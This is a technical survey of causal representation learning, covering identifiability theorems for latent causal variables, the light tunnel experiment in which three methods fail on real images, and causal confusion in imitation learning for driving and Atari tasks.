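Bing and colleagues say that their impossibility result doesn't matter for someone who only wants robust predictions, since these depend on h and not on the encoder. It doesn't matter for some goals either. If the goal is to keep electricity use low, the controller can use h to judge the state that each action would lead to, whatever the encoder stores. The designers could also put a moisture sensor in the soil during training and make its reading a second target. The result about h would then apply to moisture too, and the learner could estimate moisture correctly from photographs after the sensor is gone. But the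 designers would have supplied that variable themselves by measuring it.

Knowing h is not enough when the goal involves something that the target omits or combines with something else. Electricity use gives no information about soil moisture. If the greenhouse also had lamps, electricity use would depend on the sum of heating and lighting, and h would not determine the lighting alone. The same problem affects restrictions such as "reduce electricity use without drying out the soil", and any goal that people specify after training by pointing at a stored value. The guarantee for h also assumes infinitely many environments. With finitely many environments, h itself may be wrong outside the support of the training data.

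### Green and grue

It is hard to say why a sensible learner would avoid W2. W2 looks contrived, but so does moisture when it is written in terms of W1 and W2, as Z2 = W2 − W1².

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar puzzle with the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) applies the comparison to causal models, starting from an example by Peter Spirtes.

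Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (2007), considers two particles with positions P1 and P2 along a line. They can also be described by C = 2·P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2·P2, which contain the same information. When the particles are at 2 and 3, C is 7 and D is 8. From there, moving only the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6. Lowering only C to 4, with D still at 8, moves the particles to 0 and 4. So intervening on one variable in either description means intervening on both variables in the other.

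Spirtes considers an argument for treating the positions as the right variables. The particles are in different places, so changing C without changing D requires moving both at the same moment, and no signal could travel fast enough to coordinate the two movements. He accepts that this might settle the question for particles. In many sciences, however, the variables don't occupy separate places, and he gives gross domestic product and inflation as an example. Another of his examples is a drug that changes a patient's total cholesterol but not the difference between the levels of the two kinds. The drug acts on one variable if the variables are the total and the difference, but on two if they are the levels of each kind.

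Eberhardt extends the result from Spirtes' example to linear structural equation models in general, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. The result suggests there is no single correct set of causal variables. He then examines whether being able to intervene, or preferring simpler causal systems, could help choose one.

The available interventions do give a reason to prefer Z2 to W2 in the greenhouse. Somebody can turn up the heater and leave the soil alone, but no available control changes W1 without changing W2, because that would require adjusting the heater and the water together by exactly the right amounts. A learner can use this difference only if its data come from such separate actions and it knows, or assumes, that they do.

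### From observation to separate interventions

Without interventions or labels, the learner cannot identify the latent variables, even when they don't influence one another. Suppose Z1 and Z2 are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. If the learner rotates the pair by some angle, it gets two new variables that are also independent and standard normal. With the mixing function adjusted to undo the rotation, the new variables produce the same photographs at the same rates. If the mixing function can be nonlinear, the same problem arises for other continuous distributions, because the learner can stretch each variable until it is normal, rotate the pair, and stretch the results back.

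von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, cite two earlier works for the general impossibility. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen studied the problem in 1999 under the name of nonlinear independent component analysis. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues did so for disentangled representations, in which each stored value is supposed to capture one factor of variation. Causal relations among the latent variables make things harder still. If heating did dry the soil, the learner could replace moisture with the part of it that heating doesn't explain. It would then have two independent variables with no arrow between them, and these would fit the photographs just as well. Bing and colleagues' theorems add that a labelled target does not remove the ambiguity if the learner uses it only to check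 predictions.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues use interventions differently. They compare whole collections of observations from different environments, and they don't need a target Y. Suppose that Z1 and Z2 are independent and standard normal during normal operation. The operators then change the heater's schedule so that its average power is 1 instead of 0, and take a second collection of photographs. For any photograph, we can divide its probability density in the second collection by its density in the first. The moisture and the camera contribute equally to both densities, so their contributions cancel, leaving the ratio of the two heater distributions, exp(Z1 − ½). Taking the logarithm and adding ½ gives the heater's power, without any knowledge of the mixing function.

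In the theorem, the learner doesn't know the shapes of these distributions, so it recovers Z1 only up to a smooth stretching of the scale. The proof requires the ratio to rise or fall steadily with Z1. If the new schedule changed nothing over some range, the ratio would carry no information about Z1 there.

The operators take a third collection after changing the watering schedule so that the average moisture is 1 instead of 0. This is a perfect intervention, which means that it removes every influence that other variables had on moisture. In the stored values, W2 = W1² + noise during normal operation, as though heating caused W2. The new watering schedule raises the noise by 1 on average but leaves the W1² in place, so W2 still depends on W1. If the learner knows that all the interventions are perfect, it can therefore reject W2. If it has to allow for imperfect ones, which change a mechanism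 without cutting the influence of its causes, then W1 and W2 fit all three collections and the learner can't tell which description is right.

After the third collection, any acceptable second stored value must be independent of the first, which is enough to finish the proof. At each setting of the heater, the map from moisture to the second stored value must turn the same distribution of moisture into the same distribution of stored values. In one dimension, only one smooth increasing map and one smooth decreasing map do that, so the map must be the same at every setting, and the second stored value depends on moisture alone.

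The positive results differ in how they trade off assumptions about the mixing function against requirements on the data. The table includes the paired-data theorem of Brehmer and colleagues and a result by Burak Varici and colleagues, who also used interventions on single variables but assumed linear mixing.

| Result | Mixing function | Data required | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues | Nonlinear | Matched pairs from before and after perfect interventions on single variables | Order, and a separate rescaling of each variable |
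| Varici and colleagues | Linear | One perfect intervention per variable | Order, scale and zero point |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Nonlinear | A dataset without interventions, and one perfect intervention per variable | Order, and a separate nonlinear rescaling of each variable |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number of variables | Nonlinear | Two different perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | The same |

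The matched pairs are hard to collect because each must show the same greenhouse at the same moment with and without the intervention, while all the noise that the intervention did not replace stays fixed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues need only separate datasets, not matched pairs, but their theorem for any number of variables requires two datasets per latent variable, or twenty for ten variables. The learner must know how many variables there are and which two datasets concern the same variable, but not which variable that is. Their theorem for two variables assumes that the distributions do not happen to match a wrong assignment of interventions to variables. Both theorems assume that the mixing function is smooth and reversible, and that no causal influences cancel out exactly.

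A test of the two-variable theorem used simulated data from 50 random systems. A small neural network converted two latent variables into the two numbers in each observation. A separate model was fitted for each possible combination of causal graph and assignment of interventions. In most cases the correct model fitted held-out data best, and only the correct model approximately recovered the latent variables.

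### What a harmless ambiguity does to a goal

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that interventional data cannot remove the last ambiguity in the table. Rescaling each latent variable separately gives every intervention on the original variables an equally sparse counterpart on the rescaled ones, with the same effect on the observations. It also preserves the strength of each causal influence, in an information-theoretic sense. However, the learner can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention on the original scale.

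Some goals keep their meaning despite this ambiguity. If the learner stores the cube of the moisture, "Keep the soil at least as moist as it is in this photograph" still means the same thing, because cubing preserves order. The learner's scale could also run backwards, but one labelled comparison between a wet and a dry bed would reveal its direction.

A goal that involves averages can go wrong. For example, a controller might have to choose between keeping the moisture at 2 and taking an even chance of 0 or 3. The safe option has the higher average moisture, 2 against 1.5, but the gamble has the higher average stored value, 13.5 against 8, so a controller that maximises the expected stored value will gamble. A goal that trades moisture off against heating has the same problem, since the exchange rate depends on both scales. The learner also doesn't know that one of its variables is what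 people call moisture, so somebody still has to identify that variable and attach the goal to it.

### Fewer environments and finite data

All of these theorems assume that the learner knows the distribution in each environment exactly, and they require the number of environments to grow at least in proportion to the number of latent variables. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) gives explicit guarantees for finite samples and needs only a logarithmic number of interventions. Each intervention may act on several variables at once, and its targets can be unknown and don't have to be carefully designed. The method recovers the causal graph, the latent variables, the mixing matrix and the intervention targets.

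So few interventions might be enough because variables can be told apart by which interventions affect them. Ten interventions allow 1,024 such patterns, so they could distinguish about a thousand variables, although more may be needed depending on the theorem's constants. Needing so few interventions matters a great deal for systems with many latent variables. However, a mixing matrix describes linear mixing, like the sums and differences A and B in the earlier regression example. A camera does not mix variables linearly, so the result would apply to photographs only if some other method had already reduced the mixing to a linear one.

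### Invariance as a general recipe

In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) claim that invariance underlies most of the field's positive results, and they show that 30 identifiability results are special cases of a single theorem. This seems to contradict Bing and colleagues, who conclude that invariance alone is not enough to identify latent causal variables.

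Bing and colleagues use "invariance" to mean that the relation between the latent causes and Y stays the same across environments, while Yao and colleagues use it for any property of some latent variables that a known group of datasets shares. In matched pairs, the shared property is the exact value of the variables that did not change. In separate collections, it can be the distribution of the variables that an intervention left alone. In recordings over time, it can be the rule by which a variable changes from one moment to the next. Yao and colleagues also include the equal risks that IRM and related methods look for.

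Under the theorem, the encoder must keep all the information about the variables that share a property, and the corresponding stored values must have the same property. The stored values then contain all the information about those variables and none about any others. If a property covers several variables together, the encoder may still mix them with one another. To separate them completely, the learner needs properties that single out each variable.

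In the greenhouse, changing the heater's schedule doesn't affect the distribution of soil moisture, so its average stays at 0. The average of W2 is 1 during normal operation, because the average of Z1² is 1, and rises to 2 under the new schedule. A learner that has to store one value with an unchanged distribution would therefore reject W2. The theorems don't conflict, because Bing and colleagues' learner has no such requirement and is scored only on its predictions of electricity use.

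To impose this requirement, the learner must know in advance which datasets share a property. The basic theorem also assumes that the learner knows how many variables the property covers. Under the new heater schedule, for example, the distributions of both W1 and W2 change. A learner that didn't know that one latent variable had stayed the same could accept W1 and W2 and conclude that heating affects both. Yao and colleagues also assume that the property fails for every smooth feature that depends on a variable outside the group. They compare this with the conditions in other theorems that require an intervention to change a mechanism enough. This assumption is strong because it has to exclude every encoder that could match the distributions by accident.

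Their result also separates finding the variables from finding the causal graph. The shared property doesn't have to come from a causal intervention, and in a simulation they report, methods designed for interventions also worked with a distribution shift that didn't correspond to an intervention. Finding the graph requires more: paired perfect interventions on each variable are enough, but imperfect ones generally reveal only which variables are ancestors of which others, not which influences are direct.

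Yao and colleagues also prove that a learner generally cannot identify variables that no shared property covers. Apart from special cases, they consider it fundamentally impossible to generalise to interventions on variables that nobody intervened on in training. This agrees with Bing and colleagues' result. If the environments share only the relation between heating and electricity use, that relation covers heating but does not constrain what the learner stores about the soil.

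Their main exception is for variables that are independent of the identified ones, provided the encoder keeps all the information in the observations. This exception would help in the greenhouse, because W2 varies with the heater and moisture doesn't. A learner given the fact that moisture is independent of the heater could discard W2. But if heating dried the soil, the real moisture would also depend on the heater, and a learner that required independence would reject the variable the designers wanted.

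## The light tunnel: recovering known causes from real images

The theorems on hidden causes describe what a perfectly trained learner could recover from unlimited data. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested what three existing methods recover from photographs of a real device. They set the causes, so they could check what the methods recovered. All three failed, and two did hardly better on simplified, simulated images.

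### Five controls and a camera

The light tunnel is a tabletop chamber of a kind that Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann introduced in *The Causal Chambers* (2024). A computer sets five inputs: the brightness of a red, a green and a blue light, and the angles of two polarisers, which are filters that let through light vibrating in one direction. A camera behind the polarisers photographs the light that gets through. Other sensors measure the light's intensity at several positions, the current the light source draws, and the polarisers' angles.

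The five inputs are causal variables because the computer can change each one alone and the change shows up in the images. The optics and the camera make up the mixing function. Two different settings never produce the same image, and the function is simpler than the computer games and rendered scenes researchers often use for such tests. Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the lights' brightness until the camera overexposes. Turning the polarisers to angles θ₁ and θ₂ multiplies the light by about cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), so a difference of 60° leaves a quarter of the light that aligned polarisers pass.

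Rotating both polarisers by ten degrees leaves this factor unchanged, so a learner has to tell the two angles apart using fainter traces in the image, perhaps reflections from the polarisers' frames, or using correlations among the inputs. The images still contain enough information to predict the inputs accurately. Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images labelled with the true inputs, and it predicted the inputs of 500 new images with an R² of 0.976. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the quantity predicted, so perfect predictions score 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. On the images collected for CITRIS, the third method below, the network scored 0.914.

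This network was trained with labels, which the three methods did not have, so its score isn't a fair standard for them. But the score matters to designers because ordinary supervised training may find the variable they care about if they can label it in a few thousand images, as with the moisture sensor in the greenhouse. They need causal representation learning for variables that nobody can label.

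The tunnel's measurements are noisy, whereas many theorems assume no noise. The lights flicker 2,000 times a second, and the camera and sensors add errors, so the same inputs can produce slightly different images. The polarisers' angles also affect how strong the noise is. To see how much the noise matters, Gamella and colleagues also built a simulator without it, which computes the sensor readings from physical formulas and the images with a neural network trained on 108,900 separate photographs.

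### Scoring the recovered variables

A method can return the right variables in any order, so the score has to match them up first. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) does this by comparing every true variable with every stored one:

MCC = max over pairings π of (1/d) Σⱼ |corr(Zⱼ, Ẑ_π(j))|,

where Z are the d true variables and Ẑ the stored ones. Each true variable gets a different partner, and the score is the average strength of the correlations under the best pairing. Taking absolute values means that a scale running backwards costs nothing.

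An encoder can have a fairly high MCC and still make a serious error. In the greenhouse, an encoder that stored W1 = Z1 and W2 = Z2 + Z1² could lead a controller to dry out the soil. If heating and moisture are independent and standard normal, the two correlations are 1 and 0.58, so this encoder has an MCC of 0.79. The score can also penalise a harmless transformation. A standard normal variable and its cube have a correlation of only 0.77, although their rank correlation, which compares only the ordering of the values, is 1. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *The third pillar of causal analysis?* that how to evaluate learned causal representations is still not well understood.

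The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the errors in the causal graph's arrows. A missing or false arrow counts as one error, and a reversed arrow counts as two.

### The contrastive method

The first method, by Simon Buchholz and colleagues, learns by distinguishing data with an intervention from data without one. It assumes that each latent variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and that each has an environment in which an intervention acts on it alone. The mixing function may be nonlinear, but the implementation assumes it is noiseless.

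Gamella and colleagues generated the inputs to fit these assumptions. They collected 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions, each of which shifted the average of one input. The scores are averages over five runs with different random starting points.

| Score | Perfect score | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| SHD | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |

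The method did fairly well on the simulated images and failed on the real ones. It assigns every possible arrow a strength, and Gamella and colleagues kept only the strongest, as many as the true graph has. This follows the original method's procedure, but it would be impossible if nobody knew the true graph. Because both graphs have the same number of arrows, every missing arrow is matched by a false one, so an SHD of 2 means one wrong arrow, and 7.6 means almost four per run. On the real images, the five runs also produced very different graphs.

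Changing the training settings did not help. Across 54 combinations, the average recovery score stayed between 0.18 and 0.36. Early attempts also failed when the noise in the inputs did not average to zero.

### The multiview method

The second method, by Dingling Yao and colleagues, compares several views of the same moment, such as a photograph and a sensor reading. It trains an encoder for each view to keep exactly the information the views share. Its theorem assumes little about how the causes are distributed, but requires each view to be a smooth, reversible function of the causes behind it.

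Gamella and colleagues used the same inputs as before and paired the photographs with three other views. One contained the current and the light intensity before the second polariser, both of which depend only on the three colours. The other two each contained one polariser's angle reading. They also specified which part of the encoding should hold the shared information, so the method didn't have to learn this.

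They scored the encoding by training a further model to predict each true input from the supposedly shared part, then averaging the R² over the two encoders. The shared inputs should score near 1 and the others much lower, though not necessarily 0, because the inputs are correlated. The figures below are averages over three runs of one setting from a search over training options.

| Photograph paired with | Red | Green | Blue | First angle | Second angle |
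|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and light sensors | **0.81** | **0.71** | **0.88** | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| First angle sensor | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.13 | **0.38** | 0.11 |
| Second angle sensor | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.06 | **0.38** |

Bold marks the inputs that the two views share. The method recovered the colours reasonably well in the first row, but the second angle, which it should have discarded, scored almost as high as green. It recovered the angles less well. If the encoder for an angle sensor had passed on the sensor's reading unchanged, it would have scored nearly 1, and averaging that with an image encoder that learned nothing would still have given about 0.5. The average of 0.38 suggests that training lost information the sensor had supplied directly.

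The networks could do the task. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image encoder with labels, it recovered the two angles with an R² of 0.993, and the encoders for the angle sensors reached 0.998. Removing the noise had little effect on the multiview method's scores.

### CITRIS

The third method, CITRIS, by Phillip Lippe and colleagues, learns from sequences. It assumes that each state depends only on the one before it, and that variables don't influence each other within a time step. It also requires a record of which variable, if any, was intervened on at each step. Unlike the contrastive method, it explicitly allows for noise in the observations.

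Gamella and colleagues recorded a sequence of 100,000 steps and used 80,000 for training. Red and the first angle wandered at random, green moved towards red, and blue moved towards green. The second polariser turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. At 70% of the steps, the computer set one randomly chosen input to a random value and recorded which one it was.

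CITRIS sorts its stored values into groups, one for each cause. To score the result, another network predicts every cause from every group, which gives a grid of R² values. The diagonal scores, for predicting each cause from its own group, should be near 1, and the rest should be near 0. Gamella and colleagues calculated these scores on 1,000 extra images with independently chosen inputs, so correlations among the inputs could not raise the off-diagonal scores.

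| Score | Perfect score | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average R² on the diagonal | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| Largest R² off the diagonal | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

CITRIS retained some information about the causes, but stored it in the wrong places. Neither training for twice as long nor specifying which stored values belonged to which cause improved the result. In a separate search over training options, the same listed settings reached 0.193 on the diagonal over three runs, which is about twice the main result but still very low.

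Gamella and colleagues chose among trained CITRIS models differently from its developers, which could have put CITRIS at a disadvantage. The developers had used the true causes to choose, but Gamella and colleagues considered this unrealistic and used the training loss instead. They checked the scores during training and saw no sign that this had led them to pick a worse model.

### Wrong assumptions and failed training

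A method can fail because its assumptions are false for the data, which statisticians call misspecification. The theorem then doesn't apply, however well the training goes. A method can also fail when its assumptions hold but training doesn't find the solution that the theorem describes. This is an optimisation failure in a broad sense, since the cause may be the training algorithm, the network's design or how the data were prepared.

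The simulator helps tell these apart, because it keeps the inputs and removes the noise. With simulated images, the contrastive method's MCC rose from 0.285 to 0.891, so Gamella and colleagues blame its assumption of noiseless mixing. They suggest that noise makes it hard for the method to detect the interventions. But the simulator also smooths out some of the reflections, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of noise. Adding artificial noise to the simulated images would be a cleaner test.

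CITRIS and the multiview method failed with or without noise, so noise cannot be the main reason. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the methods failed because their implementations are fragile. This explanation is less certain, because the simulated data could still violate some other assumption or contain too few examples. The researchers could not find out why CITRIS failed, and they propose trying a version of the tunnel in which only the three colours vary.

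The distinction affects what researchers should do next. A theorem that allows for noise might make the contrastive method work, but a more general theorem would not help a method that already fails when its assumptions roughly hold. Gamella and colleagues argue that the field has worked mostly on weakening assumptions and too little on making existing methods work.

Gamella and colleagues call the failures catastrophic, except for a single multiview result. To rule out their own mistakes, they had the methods' developers help them run the code, and they first tried each method on synthetic data like that in its original paper. They also thank Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multiview method, for discussions.

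The experiment tests only part of the theory. The researchers programmed one input to depend on another, so the results cannot show whether causes in nature follow a linear model, for example. The experiment also tests only one method from each family, and the researchers favoured methods with available code. Gamella and colleagues consider only failure informative, because a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones, while success does not rule out failure elsewhere.

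### Tests since 2025

Several later papers use the light tunnel for other tasks. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) tests an invariance method on sensor readings, where the variables are given. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) includes the tunnel's images, but first passes them through CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset as Gamella and colleagues to predict sensor readings from known inputs. None of them tests whether the five inputs can be recovered from the images, so they give no reason to revise the 2025 result.

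Finding the graph is difficult even when the variables are given. *CausalArena* (2026) tests causal discovery on the tunnel's named variables. GIES, an established algorithm that uses interventions, found 72% of the true arrows, but only 42% of the arrows it reported were correct. Its structural Hamming distance (SHD), which counts differences from the true graph, was 71, while two methods that found no true arrows had an SHD of 57. A method that reports almost no arrows can therefore get a better SHD than one that finds most of them.

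*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the true causes are hard to obtain for real datasets, so researchers often use simulations to score recovered variables. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides simulated scenes for this purpose, such as a ball on a slope. When the data did not strictly meet the methods' assumptions, every method's average MCC across three scenes was below 0.6. One method had an average MCC of 0.43 but an R² of 0.97 for a block of variables taken together. It kept nearly all the information about those variables but did not separate them, which it was not designed to do.

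Robots are a natural next step because their joint angles are known and a camera can film their movements. *ROPES* (2025) treats estimating a robot arm's joint angles as causal representation learning, using images collected while intervening on the joints, without pose labels. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) say that existing guarantees often rest on highly stylised assumptions, so they pursue the weaker goal of recovering a group of variables as a whole. They prove that a learner can do this from interventions that act on several variables at once, even if nobody knows which ones. The interventions must together vary the group enough, and the group must include every direct cause of its members.

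In their experiment, the method kept much of the information about such a group even though the data broke further assumptions. However, the robot was simulated. The guarantee also allows the encoder to mix the variables within the group. If the group contains a shoulder and an elbow, a controller told to hold one stored value fixed may move both joints, much as the greenhouse controller let the soil dry out. An instruction to match the pose in a photograph would still work for those joints, because two poses have the same stored values only if the joints are at the same angles.

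## Imitating a driver: causal discovery over learned image features

A learner may be able to act well without recovering every causal variable if it can identify which of its features the right action depends on. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, applied causal discovery to this smaller problem. In imitation learning, a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy.

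### The light that comes on with the brakes

De Haan and colleagues imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks predict the recorded actions well, but only the one that can't see the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

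A made-up example shows how such a bad rule can score so well. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames in every 200 frames of video, all in one stretch, and the light lags the brake pedal by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is 99% accurate. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on.

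In the causal graph, the previous observation and the previous action both influence the current observation, including the light. The pedestrian in the current observation has an arrow to the driver's current action, but the light does not. The light still predicts the action, because a pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still there. Once the network is driving, its own past actions control the light, and the correlation no longer holds. Testing the network on more recordings of the human driver can't reveal this. De Haan and colleagues call the problem causal misidentification, but most later papers call it causal confusion.

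They find the same pattern in an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it collided 6.49 times on average, against 3.38 for the network without this history.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the road hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. If the hazard is invisible to the camera, hiding the light will not be enough, because the network still lacks the information the driver used.

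### One network for every graph

De Haan and colleagues first tried to find the causes from the demonstrations alone. Standard discovery algorithms test whether a variable still carries information about the expert's action once the previous observation and action are known. This test fails in MountainCar, a simple control task in which a car has to climb a hill. The two true causes of the expert's action share 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with it, and the nuisance feature, the previous action, shares 0.654. Given the previous observation and action, these figures fall to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would find no causes. This is because the car's previous state and action fully determine its current state, which therefore adds no information.

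Their method searches for the causes by intervention instead. Each of the n features may or may not have an arrow to the action, so there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. If the features are the pedestrian, the brake light and the car's speed, there are eight. We can write each graph as a mask G of ones and zeros, so (1, 0, 1) keeps the pedestrian and the speed and hides the brake light.

Training a separate network for each mask would soon become impractical. De Haan and colleagues train a single network on all of them:

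π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

Here X is the list of features, and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its entry in the mask G. The network f also receives G, so it can distinguish a masked feature from one whose value is zero. During training, each example gets a random mask, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the unmasked features. After training, setting G to (1, 0, 1) gives a policy that ignores the light.

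### Choosing a graph by acting or by asking

The demonstrations do not show which mask is right, since a mask that keeps the light may predict them best. De Haan and colleagues offer two ways to choose. The first, policy execution, lets the candidate policies act:

1. Give every feature a weight of zero, which makes all masks equally likely.
2. Draw a mask with probability proportional to exp(w·G), where w is the list of weights, and use its policy for a whole episode.
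3. Record the total reward, and refit the weights by linear regression on all the masks tried so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the most probable mask.

Suppose the features are just the pedestrian and the light, and that the policies earn 10 points with neither, 90 with the pedestrian alone, 20 with the light alone and 30 with both. The regression gives the pedestrian a weight of +45 and the light a weight of −25, so the method keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. It needs only one weight per feature and a constant, rather than a score for each of the 2ⁿ graphs, but it assumes that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of reward, whatever else is visible.

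The second way is to query the expert. The learner runs policies with random masks, finds the states in which they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then scores the masks by the expert's answers. For example, when a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, a policy that relies on the light disagrees with one that ignores it. The expert answers that the car should brake, which counts against the policy that relies on the light. This is a distinguishing situation, and the query works as an intervention because the learner's own driving has separated the light from the hazard.

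Each approach has practical limits. De Haan and colleagues point out that it may be too dangerous to put a human driver in the situations a half-trained network gets into. Policy execution avoids this, but it requires untested policies to drive the car and somebody to supply a reward.

The two approaches also have different targets. Expert queries are used to find the causes of the expert's actions, which may differ from what the designers want. If the driver slows down only near speed cameras, a correct graph has an arrow from cameras to braking, and an imitator that follows it will speed everywhere else. Policy execution selects the mask that earns the most reward, so its success depends on whether the reward captures the intended goal.

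### Named state variables and Atari images

De Haan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks and made each one harder by revealing the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), they added the previous action to the state variables. In three Atari games, they printed a symbol for it on the screen. The demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error).

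| Task | Source of the features | Number of features | Candidate graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Given state variables | 3 | 8 |
| Hopper | Given state variables | 14 | 16,384 |
| Pong, Enduro | Autoencoder on images | 30 | About 1.07 billion |
| UpNDown | Autoencoder on images | 50 | About 1.13 quadrillion |

The extra information hurt ordinary cloning. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better than the network without it, but scored lower when it played.

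When the variables were given, policy execution found the correct causes in both tasks and performed nearly as well as a clone that had never seen the previous action. It needed tens of episodes, whereas GAIL, an imitation method that matches whole trajectories, needed about 1,500 on Hopper. Querying the expert also found the correct causes but closed only part of the performance gap. It took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert corrects the imitator in the states it reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries for similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

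The Atari games had no given variables, so De Haan and colleagues learned features with a β-VAE, a type of autoencoder whose training encourages disentangled features. They chose the smallest number of features that still gave good reconstructions, judging by eye. Cloning from these features instead of the raw images already lowered performance somewhat.

Policy execution improved on the confounded clone in all three games. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched a clone that used autoencoder features from images without the printed number. De Haan and colleagues checked the selected mask in Pong by randomising the features it dropped and decoding the result. The ball and paddles stayed in place while the printed number changed, so the method had separated the number from the ball and paddles. Expert queries did not work in the Atari games, and De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement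 with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

These are real successes on images, but the researchers added the nuisance feature themselves, as a symbol at a fixed place on the screen. Such a symbol is probably easier to isolate than a light in a photograph of a car's interior. They say they validated the method only in "somewhat simpler synthetic settings" meant to mimic realistic ones.

### When a feature mixes the light with the road

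The mask can only keep or drop whole features, and an autoencoder's features need not match the causal variables. Let P be 1 if there is a pedestrian ahead and L be 1 if the light is on, and suppose the autoencoder stores F1 = P + L and F2 = P − L. The right policy uses P alone, but none of the four masks isolates it:

- Keeping both features lets the network recover the light as (F1 − F2)/2, so the original problem remains.
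- Keeping only F1 gives the value 1 both for a pedestrian with the light off and for an empty road with the light on. If the car brakes at 1, it can't release the brakes after the pedestrian leaves. If it doesn't, it never starts braking.
- Keeping only F2 makes the car brake for a pedestrian, but the light then comes on and F2 falls to 0, the same value as for an empty road with the light off. The car releases the brakes, the light goes out, and the cycle starts again.
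- Keeping neither hides the pedestrian.

More episodes or more expert queries would not help, because the right policy is not among the candidates. De Haan and colleagues tested a version of this by applying a fixed random rotation to the MountainCar variables. The rotation lowered the reward modestly after 30 episodes of policy execution, from −137 to −145, and by more after 20 expert queries, from −140 to −165. However, this task has only three variables.

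The method may also need more than one mask. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) note in *ReCCoVER* that it assumes the same causes throughout an episode. They give the example of a medical system that should ignore arm pain in a patient with a heart attack but consider it in a patient with an arm injury. They applied the masked network to reinforcement learning to find situations in which an agent should use different features. In their tests, on a taxi task and a grid world, the features were again supplied.

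### Invariance across backgrounds and camera angles

Another approach compares environments instead of searching through masks. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extended invariant causal prediction to reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a task in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a block MDP, the learner receives observations instead of the state. The hidden states, their dynamics and the reward are the same in every environment, but each environment produces observations from the states differently, for example through a different camera angle.

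Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each observation determines the hidden state that produced it, so nothing important is out of view.
- The variables influence one another only from one time step to the next, not within a time step.
- Each environment differs by an intervention on a single observed variable, and none of these interventions touches the reward's causes or their causes.

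By the theorem, the direct causes of the reward, the causes of those causes, and so on are together enough to predict future rewards in every environment. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward. Predicting later rewards also requires the velocities of the cart and pole.

The corresponding algorithm runs invariant causal prediction on the reward, then on each cause it finds, until no new causes appear. It assumes linear relations and, like invariant causal prediction, searches through subsets of variables, which takes a lot of computation. It also requires the hidden state's variables to be among the observed columns, so the theorem doesn't show how to find them in pixels. The algorithm also can't make up for variation missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that a representation can pass every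 training test while including an irrelevant variable that stays constant during training, and then fail when that variable changes.

For images, Zhang and colleagues use a neural network with one encoder for what the environments share and another for what is specific to each. They train the network to predict the next image and the reward. A separate classifier predicts the environment from the shared features, and training penalises the shared encoder when those predictions are accurate. They prove a bound on the resulting errors in predicted future reward, but it depends on the worst prediction errors over all observations. With a discount factor of 0.99 (each later step counts for 1% less), a reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to a total error of 1. The bound also does not guarantee that training will find an accurate representation.

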